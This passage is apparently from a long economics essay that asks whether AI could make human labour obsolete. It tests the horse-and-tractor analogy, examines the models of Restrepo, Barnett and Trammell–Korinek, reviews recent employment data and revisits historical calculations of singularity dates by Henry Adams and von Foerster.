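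The record of rising employment is still evidence, but it has a weakness that Wiener pointed out in *Cybernetics*. He wrote that social statistics are reliable only over long runs under constant conditions, and he saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process. The two centuries of job growth mostly involved machines that could do only a few kinds of work. The employment of horses also rose until about 1900.

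### How horses lost their work

When canals spread through England in the eighteenth century, a horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo on water as on a road. Although that might have put most carthorses out of work, the country's demand for horses held up because cheap transport led people to send far more goods.

Railways looked like an even greater threat to horses' work. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one was left. But trains carried passengers and freight only as far as the station, and horses took them the rest of the way. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled. In the United States, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. They suggest that an economist of the time might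 have dismissed worries about horses losing work as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", the mistake of thinking there is only a fixed amount of work for horses to do.

The internal combustion engine could do more kinds of horse work than the steam engine, but on farms decades passed before it could do all of them. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, early tractors were good at ploughing but too heavy and low to work among growing corn or cotton. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how later designs took over the remaining tasks. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between the rows, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling.

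In 1940, 53% of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. Farmers had a strong reason to replace their remaining horses, because each one needed about three acres of cropland for feed. Between 1880 and 1920, work animals on farms ate the produce of roughly 22% of the cropland Americans harvested.

### How quickly the horses went

*Horses* (December 2025), the best-known recent version of the comparison, argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. It is a five-minute talk given that summer by Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Jones says that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries and that horses "didn't notice at all" for the first 120 years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

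Jones tells a similar story about chess. Computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. That reversal requires a swing of roughly 760 points, which would take about fifteen years at the rate he gives. This is still short compared with the decades in which computers were no threat to grandmasters.

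Jones then describes his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began answering some of them that December. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of his cost.

Cheaper answers increased the demand for answers, much as canals increased the demand for transport, but this time the machine met all the added demand. If the number of questions put to Jones's colleagues fell by the same proportion as his did, people were answering about 800 of nearly 31,000 questions, or less than 3%. Answering questions was only part of his job, as Jones says, and few employers are as well placed as an AI company to automate such work.

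He hopes that people will get two decades, as he says horses did, but expects "a lot less". Horses had longer than that. Other writers say the horse population had fallen by 70% by 1950 and 85% by 1960, and Olmstead and Rhode's figures fit this slower decline much better.

| What Olmstead and Rhode count | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses and mules of all ages | 26.7 million (1918) | Under 3 million (1960) | About 89% |
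| Horsepower of farm work animals | 16.5 million (1930) | 7.7 million (1950) | 53% |
| Horses living off farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 380,000 (1925) | 89% |

The number of farm horses and mules did fall by about 90%, but over 42 years. Between 1930 and 1950, the power that farm animals supplied fell by only about half. A working animal supplied roughly one horsepower, so about 7.7 million working animals were left in 1950, around 70% below the 1918 peak for animals of all ages. Adding non-farm horses to these counts wouldn't explain Jones's figure, because nearly all of them were gone before 1930.

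Non-farm horses, many of them in cities, are a better example for Jones than the ones he chose. Their numbers fell by 89% in fifteen years. Farm horses lasted longer because the tractor took over their tasks one at a time. An AI that becomes good at the parts of a job one at a time might displace workers at this slower pace, even if it overtakes them suddenly at each part.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

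Many economists doubt that machines could leave people without work, even if the machines were better at everything. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for anyone else. Even someone who is worse at everything can have one. Mokyr and colleagues therefore expect that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform" alongside much more capable robots.

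Horses had a comparative advantage too. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (one ton-mile is a ton of goods carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing even though the tractor ploughs five times as fast.

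Suppose a farmer has a horse and a tractor, must plough 3 acres a day, and can sell any haulage. Without the horse, the tractor spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day.

The farmer will keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles are worth more than its upkeep. If upkeep costs $1.50 a day, the price of haulage must be above 15 cents a ton-mile. The next table, which uses invented prices, also shows what happens when the tractor improves.

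| What the tractor can do in a day | Haulage the horse adds | Price per ton-mile | Value of the horse's day | Farmer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles | 20 cents | $2.00 | Keep the horse |
| 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles | 10 cents | $1.00 | Sell it |
| 5 acres or 100 ton-miles | 20 ton-miles | 10 cents | $2.00 | Keep it |
| 5 acres or 100 ton-miles | 20 ton-miles | 5 cents | $1.00 | Sell it |
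| 10 acres or 50 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles | 20 cents | $1.00 | Sell it |

The horse has the same comparative advantage in ploughing in each of the first four rows, but the farmer sells it in two of them. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but doesn't guarantee that the job will pay for the horse's upkeep. Similarly, Wiener's labourer might have had a comparative advantage at digging in awkward corners and still have been unable to live on the pay.

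Better machines can help the horse. In the third row, the tractor hauls twice as much, so each hour of ploughing that the horse saves is worth more. But better tractors also tend to make haulage cheaper, and in the fourth row the lower price cancels the gain.

Cheaper goods may reduce only part of the cost of upkeep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needs a stable, a vet and a good deal of its owner's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after animals. Workers could be in a similar position if AI makes many goods cheap but not housing. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition from machines for land and energy would make necessities more expensive.

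### How people differ from horses

The tractor displaced people as well as horses, so the two can be compared directly. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, the work of about 1.7 million full-time workers. White writes that millions of people left farming after the Second World War for factories, services and other jobs. Farmhands could learn new work, such as welding or keeping accounts, but horses could do little except pull and carry.

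That versatility also explains why the first industrial machines caused no lasting mass unemployment. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge that factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving after 1815 and that the incomes of most home workers fell. But machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New industries followed, so a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator. This explanation is convincing for the nineteenth century, but it depends on machines being able to do only a limited range of work. A machine that could also learn the new jobs would leave the weaver's child without that alternative.

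In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that AI will remain different enough from people to leave them useful work. He calls two workers perfect substitutes if one is better than the other by the same factor at every task. In the last row of the table, the tractor is ten times as good as the horse at both ploughing and hauling, so the horse has no comparative advantage left. Tabarrok thinks engines were perfect substitutes for horses in this sense. AI, by contrast, he thinks might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists. He adds that even people with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes.

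Engines became close substitutes for horses only after decades of improvement. For years, tractors could plough well but could not cultivate row crops at all. AI's uneven abilities today are therefore weak evidence about how well it will substitute for people later. Tabarrok himself says advances in robotics could make AI a closer substitute. He would worry most about expensive robots with merely human-level intelligence, which could take many jobs without making the economy much richer.

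His second argument is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer, for example, earns more by driving a tractor. The difference is real, but Tabarrok overstates it, because canals were a new technology that needed horses to pull the barges and multiplied the load each horse could pull. If a machine can work almost as well without a person, its owner has little reason to hire one. Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts this point in *You are not a horse*, although he is sceptical of the horse comparison. He writes that a human and an AI working together must produce noticeably more than the AI alone to justify the human's wage.

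Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this difference critical, along with the power to vote and revolt. They wrote that Leontief had missed important differences between people and horses, but he had himself pointed out in 1979 that people can vote. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Without such a scheme, ownership would protect only some people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing. Dividends and votes could also keep people comfortable without making their labour worth buying.

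Finally, the decline in horse numbers has no close human equivalent. Owners decided how many horses to breed and bred fewer as demand fell, but employers don't decide how many people are born. If demand for human work collapsed, the people would still be there, but their wages would fall or fewer of them would have jobs.

### Whether people will keep paying people

Even if machines could do everything, customers might prefer to get some things from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought this was the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy. People go to the theatre to see human performers, and regulars choose a bar partly for its hospitality. Tabarrok likewise expects the owners of AI to spend much of their new wealth on things that people make or do.

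Albrecht tries to put a number on this. He defines the horse outcome as one in which no dollar that anyone spends reaches a human worker at any point in the supply chain. Suppose that AI takes over 85% of the economy completely. The other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, in which human labour makes up at least 30% of the value. Labour's share of all spending is then at least

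0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5%. Albrecht adds that a small share of a much larger economy could still be a lot of money. If workers receive about 60% of income today, their total pay would stay the same at 4.5% as long as the economy became about thirteen times as large.

The arithmetic is right, but Albrecht goes too far in calling 4.5% the lowest possible figure. It is a minimum only if at least 15% of spending still goes to such goods and services and they still contain at least 30% human labour. If those figures dropped to 3% and 10%, labour would receive only 0.3%. The calculation therefore depends on how much people will want to spend on human work, which is the point in dispute.

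The economist Philip Trammell expects that share to shrink. Albrecht calls Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* the best argument that this time is different. Trammell grants that people may at first spend more on live music and handmade goods as they get richer, but he thinks AI will keep inventing new things to buy that will compete with human services for the same money. He compares this with Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20% as new drinks appeared, even though many people stayed loyal to it. If spending on human services shrank in the same proportion, Albrecht's 15% would become 6% and labour's share would fall to 1.8%.

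Trammell also argues that services performed by people, such as concerts, will compete with superior AI entertainment for customers' time, and with beachfront land and other scarce goods for their money. As machines get cheaper to build, people may also invest a growing share of their income, which would leave less for services of any kind.

Albrecht replies that people have spent more on services as they have grown richer, and that services pay a larger share of their revenue to workers than manufacturing does. He cites research attributing more than three-quarters of the shift from farming to manufacturing to services to rising incomes rather than changes in prices. This is good evidence that richer people want more health care and education. But for most of that period only people could provide these services, so it is weak evidence about whether patients and students will insist on a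 human once a machine can do the job.

Albrecht describes a more direct test, an experiment in which buyers learned that other people would be unable to buy the same artwork. The value they put on it rose by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if an AI had. People apparently value human origin for some goods, but a premium on artwork can't show whether they will keep spending 15% of their income on human work, as Albrecht's calculation requires.

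Albrecht's definition also sets a standard that horses would meet. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in January 1999, almost all kept for recreation. Demand for horses never fell to zero, because some people want to ride them and a tractor can't replace that. Demand for human performers and carers could last for the same reason, but it would have to support billions of people, not a few million.

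## What human labour would be worth if machines could do all work

Albrecht and Trammell disagree about how much people will pay for human work once machines can do it too. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out what human work would be worth if machines could do all of it. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, but workers' share of income would shrink towards zero.

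### Restrepo's assumptions

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computation can do any job people now do, and he defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do this. Even with that knowledge, automating a job may not be worthwhile. An AI therapist as good as any human, for example, might still cost too much to run.

The assumption covers manual work, because computers can control machines. Restrepo suggests counting the energy those machines use as part of compute. The assumption also covers work that seems to need a human touch. He thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of one, and asks whether parents would refuse far better treatment for their sick child because no human provided it.

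He also assumes that compute will keep growing without limit. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second at their peak and could one day reach 10⁵⁴.

For any one kind of work, the amount done is then

X = L + q/α

where L is hours of human labour, q is the compute spent on the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one human hour. If α is 5 for bookkeeping, 20 human hours and 50 units of compute give 30 hours' worth of bookkeeping.

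Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, is essential to growth. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows. He suggests that this kind includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

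He then shows that machines will eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people delivered goods while compute expanded everything else, the limited number of human hours would make deliveries scarcer and more expensive until it became worthwhile to use compute for them. Comparative advantage would not keep people and machines to separate tasks, because a growing economy needs more of every kind of bottleneck work than people can supply.

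### Why people and compute add up

Before AGI, people and computers make each other more valuable. Better route-planning software makes each delivery driver more productive, and the software is useless without drivers. Once compute can also drive, a driver's hour only saves the compute that would have done the same driving, so human labour acts as extra compute.

If people and compute are the only scarce inputs, and doubling both doubles output, then

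Y = A × (Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Restrepo adds another term for any supplementary work that only people do.

The same reasoning applies to wages. If one unit of compute produces $20 of output a day, and replacing a bookkeeper takes 5 units, her work is worth $100 a day. An employer would use compute rather than pay her more, and would lose her to a competitor by offering less. If she can also do audits, where replacing her takes 8 units, she will switch to those and earn $160 a day.

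The effect of better algorithms on a worker's wage depends on which tasks they improve. If they halve the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute produces twice as much and her wage stays the same. If they halve it only for the work she does, her wage falls by nearly half.

Supplementary work that people still do pays less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise machines would take it over. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated. He calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. The people doing it would keep their jobs because they were paid too little to be worth replacing.

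### Steady wages and a vanishing share

The formula gives a labour share of H / (Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. In the table below, one unit of compute produces one unit of output, and replacing all workers would take 60 units.

| Compute (Q) | Output (Q + 60) | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 540 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 5,940 | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| 9,940 | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |

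Compute doubles about eight times between the first row and the last. Workers are no poorer, but almost all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

The real economy has much further to go. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as all the world's computers. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain provides, the labour share would fall below 1% only after total compute had grown 8 million to 800 million times, or 23 to 30 doublings. This estimate is rough because a machine may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

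### Whether this is economic obsolescence

Restrepo's workers are not economically obsolete, as long as their old wages covered their living costs and those costs haven't risen.

He argues that total wages can't fall. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people had before AGI. They would produce as much as 1% of the workforce used to. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If those wages were lower than the old ones, the move would increase total output, so in a competitive economy it would already have happened.

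The result concerns the total, so some people could lose a great deal while others gained more. It also starts from an economy with no automation. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

Restrepo's own account of the transition gives reason for this doubt. If AI could do every job in a hospital except nursing, nurses would become scarce as the rest of the hospital expanded, and their pay would rise sharply. Once robots could nurse too, pay would drop at once to the cost of the compute that could replace a nurse. Restrepo finds that such drops happen when algorithms are the limiting factor and compute is plentiful. If compute is the limiting factor, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout.

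His title describes a different loss, in which the economy no longer depends on workers as a group. If half the workers stopped working, output would fall by 30% in the first row of the table but by only 0.3% in the last. Each worker is still worth hiring, so workers have not become economically obsolete, but their extreme relative decline could weaken them politically.

### Land, energy and wages too low to live on

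Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research group Epoch AI, assumes a similar kind of AGI but expects much lower wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

His main reason is that production needs some things that investment can't increase, such as land. He uses a standard formula, which can be written as

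Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is equipment and buildings, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. AGI that can replace any worker acts like an enormous increase in L. If labour and equipment multiply while land stays fixed, each additional worker has less land to work with, and wages fall.

The next table assumes that c is 0.05, so landowners receive 5% of income, and that technology stays the same.

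| Growth in labour and equipment | Wage (start = 100) | Rent per acre (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 71 | 708 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50 | 501,000 |

The wage falls slowly when measured in goods generally, and fairly modest technological progress could make up the difference. But after a thousandfold expansion, an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. A person who once spent 1% of their wages on the land that grew their food would now need ten times their entire wage to rent it. In this formula, better technology raises wages and rents equally, so it would help only if it produced food from much less land.

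Farmland was scarce before the Industrial Revolution too, and population growth pushed wages down to subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level, because people would starve and labour would become scarcer. Barnett points out that AI workers would remove this floor, because they need only hardware and energy and could keep multiplying at wages on which humans would starve.

Barnett also gives a reason why wages might fall sooner. AIs could multiply as fast as computer hardware, whereas doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits. AI workers would then have too few factories and roads to work with. Barnett thinks rapid innovation could outweigh this for many years, but not forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years.

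Barnett and Restrepo therefore differ mainly over the fixed input. Restrepo acknowledges that his thought experiment fails if production needs other scarce resources, because workers in the zone without AGI would have to compete with machines for them. He expects the harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns to land would still rise combined, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". However, many people own no land, so they would not receive its returns.

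The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) shows that wages could fall even without a fixed input. Suppose investors can buy either robots or equipment for human workers. When robots improve, investors move money out of the equipment, and workers with fewer tools produce less. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages there rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots'. Restrepo's zone avoids this problem because its workers need no tools that anyone else wants.

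People could live well on very low wages if they had other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, predict that living standards will rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns.

### When growth accelerates

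Restrepo treats the growth of compute as given, so output in his model grows quickly only if compute does. Using AI for science speeds up growth further but doesn't lead to a mathematical singularity. Trammell and Korinek let the economy reinvest its output in more machines, which can produce much faster growth.

Today, extra machines are of limited use without extra workers, and the richest economies have grown by roughly 2% a year per person. If machines could replace workers throughout production, including in building more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. The economy would grow exponentially even if technology stayed the same, and faster than exponentially if the machines kept improving.

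Land would still limit growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't accumulate. Labour and land together receive about two-thirds of income today, so technological progress of 1% a year gives 1.5% growth. If machines replaced labour and land's 5% were the only such share left, the same progress would give 20% growth.

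Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard resource limit will constrain growth in the foreseeable future. They note that humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. But if energy use also grew by 20% a year, it would increase 5,000-fold in 47 years. The faster growth they describe would bring Barnett's limits much closer.

Automating research alone would do less. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that doubling research effort eventually makes technology about 26% more advanced than it would have been. The richer economy can then afford 26% more AI researchers, but they improve technology by only another 8%, and each further round adds less. The estimates for computer chips and AI software are high enough that each round of improvement would be larger than the last, though even then research might have to wait for information that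 only real-world activity can supply.

Full automation doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. In a growing economy wages rise, so even an expensive robot that never improves will eventually be cheaper than a worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a collapse in labour's share of income will probably come at some point, whether or not current data suggest this is near.

### Work that people still have to do

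The labour share collapses only if machines can do every bottleneck task. Suppose a house takes 100 hours of paperwork and 100 hours of construction, and AI learns to do the paperwork for almost nothing. If all the clerks become builders, the number of houses doubles and then stops growing, however much compute is available. Builders are now the scarce input, so they receive nearly all the income and the labour share rises.

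Manual work is an obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate. Restrepo's way of including manual work also obscures a difficulty. Robots need motors, metal and factories as well as computation and energy, and the supply of these physical inputs may grow much more slowly than computing power.

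A shortage of machinery could push wages either way. If robots can do construction but are slow to build, human builders will earn a premium until there are enough robots. If AI can replace workers everywhere but factories are scarce, the increase in labour supply that Barnett describes will lower everyone's pay. Manual work would protect wages permanently only if machines could never do some essential part of it at a reasonable cost. Trammell and Korinek doubt this, arguing that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that can match all of them could also do any new job that people invent.

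Checking the machines' work could be another bottleneck. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours drafting a contract and one hour checking it. If AI does the drafting, the lawyer can finish at most five times as many contracts, however much compute is available. Restrepo excludes this case by assuming that AI systems need no human guidance.

Much depends on why a person is checking. If the aim is to catch errors, machines can learn to check too. Once the error rate is low enough, the lawyer might also check only one contract in a hundred, and so handle a hundred times as many. But clients or the law might require a human to approve each contract, however reliable the AI. The lawyer's pay would then depend on that requirement. Barnett expects people to distrust AGI in government and management at first, which would leave humans a niche until the distrust wore off. Korinek, in work that he and Trammell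 cite, suggests a more durable role for people as the final judges of what AI should value.

Customers' preference for human work could also preserve some jobs. Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example, but add that such jobs may not undermine Restrepo's main result. Output could keep growing without more athletes, so the result only requires AI to take over enough work to sustain growth.

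### Whether compute will be abundant

Thompson and colleagues are more concerned about the assumption that compute will grow without limit. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which AI mostly uses, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold increase. But algorithms also have theoretical limits.

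They cited a best score of 16% in August 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, to show how little extra compute sometimes achieves. That evidence is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3.

Their point about cost doesn't depend on that test. Firms still give people some visual inspection work that machines can already do, because automating it is too expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for much of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If costs fell slowly enough, firms might never find it worth building the computers that Restrepo's result requires. Compute would then level off, and the labour share would settle above zero.

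The timing depends heavily on how fast computing capacity grows. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. If total compute kept up that pace, the 23 to 30 doublings needed to bring the labour share below 1% would take 19 to 25 years. If each doubling took five years, the same number would take 115 to 150 years. Better algorithms would shorten both estimates, since halving the compute needed for every task has the same effect on the labour share as doubling the number of computers. None of these figures includes the time needed to develop AGI.

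### Employment so far

The best American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do or assist with. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

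Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. In the two most exposed groups, it is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

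Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But it remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. It has also widened from 15% in a year, long after interest rates peaked, which makes a purely temporary cause less likely.

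Banque de France's *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study, found similarly that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

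In a November 2026 report with the group RAISE US, the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-research group, extended the 2005–2019 growth of white-collar employment to the present and compared the result with the actual number of jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the actual number was about 1.5 million lower, mainly because firms never hired people for those jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

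The number depends heavily on the trend chosen. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's own chief economist, used the years 2015–2019 and a different group of industries, and found a gap twice as large. This method also can't separate AI from anything else that changed after 2019, so it is much weaker evidence about AI than the payroll study, which compares workers of the same age in different occupations.

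These studies can show whether AI is starting to replace some workers, but they can't test Restrepo's or Barnett's long-run conclusions, because those apply to an economy in which machines can do all work, and no country has one. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says it is too early to determine even AI's present effect on total employment, partly because few firms use it extensively.

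Rising wages now would not refute the pessimists either. Barnett expects that wages may rise for years before they fall. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which automation raises wages until machines can do nearly everything, then lowers them. A fall in hiring would also be ambiguous, because workers in Restrepo's model leave newly automated tasks too, even as total wages grow.

Restrepo assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one, but in the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment has adjusted while base pay has not. A graduate whose work would save an employer $100 of compute a day earns nothing if nobody hires her, so workers could lose income during the transition even if Restrepo is right about the eventual outcome.

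A closer test would be whether pay in an occupation that AI can perform completely settles at the cost of the compute that could replace a worker. Even a clear result would support only his account of wages. Whether the labour share tends to zero would still depend on machines taking over every bottleneck and on compute continuing to grow.

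## Dates calculated from accelerating growth

Arguments about wages in a fully automated economy leave open when such an economy might arrive. Some writers have tried to calculate a date from history. They reason that if change has been speeding up in a regular way, the pattern should lead to a year in which it must end or turn into something else. The calculation requires no judgement about what any particular machine can do. The method is older than the computer, and the first dates it produced did not concern machines taking over.

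### Henry Adams and the square root of time

The American historian Henry Adams dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out a rule for when a substance can exist as a solid, a liquid or a gas. Adams proposed that human thought also has phases, and that it passes from one to the next as suddenly as water turns to steam.

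In Adams's scheme, a very long religious phase ended around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes introduced mechanical ways of thinking. An electric phase followed around 1900, and an "ethereal" phase would come next. Adams assumed that the speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the previous one, so each phase would last the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. He calculated the dates for a mechanical phase of 300 years and then asked what difference another hundred years would make.

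| Phase | If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years | If it lasted 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1600 to 1900 | 1600 to 2000 |
| Electric | √300 ≈ 17.3 years, to 1917 | √400 = 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17.3 ≈ 4.2 years, to 1921 | √20 ≈ 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Adams calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" at the end of the ethereal phase, in 1921 or about 2025. He thought the mind might then settle into pure mathematics and metaphysics, and that a very long period without change might follow. Alternatively, people might go on to master the forces inside the atom, with results "as surprising as the change of water to vapor". Humans do the thinking in both cases, and Adams did not mean that machines would overtake them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has since argued, for reasons unrelated to phases, that the singularity was over by 1918, which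 is earlier than both of Adams's dates.

The square-root rule cannot be a real law of history, because the dates it gives depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905. Three hundred years is also 3 centuries, and the square root of 3 is about 1.73, so the phase would last about 173 years, until 2073.

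The dates also depend on when the mechanical phase ended, and Adams was unsure. He suggested that a physicist might end it around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. The same arithmetic would then put the limit of thought in 1890, more than eighteen years before he finished the essay. The rule itself also doesn't lead to a limit, because the phases never stop. After the ethereal phase, the next three would last about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and every later one would last slightly more than a year. Adams nevertheless ended his calculation with the ethereal phase.

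He had little evidence for the law of squares. He estimated that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, and he applied that century's acceleration to all of history. He first compared this with a comet falling towards the sun, found that the comet sped up far too slowly, and turned to electricity for a better match. He acknowledged that historians would have to assume the law as an experiment, and that a physicist should try another formula if one did not fit the facts.

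### The doomsday equation

Half a century later, a much more careful calculation gave a date close to Adams's later one. The journal *Science* published *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) on 4 November 1960. Its full title includes the date Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems.

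Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can form a more effective coalition against hunger and other dangers, almost like a single player in a game against nature. The mathematician Sarah Hart writes in *News just in* (2026) that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think. A larger population develops better technology, which keeps more people alive, so the growth rate rises with the population.

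If doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate, the result is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the date, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

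In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the calculated date. Raising 66.87 to the power of 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The table shows the same calculation for two later years, alongside United Nations estimates.

| Year | Years remaining | Population from the formula | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 8% too low |
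| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.03 billion | 5.32 billion | 5% too low |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.4 times too high |

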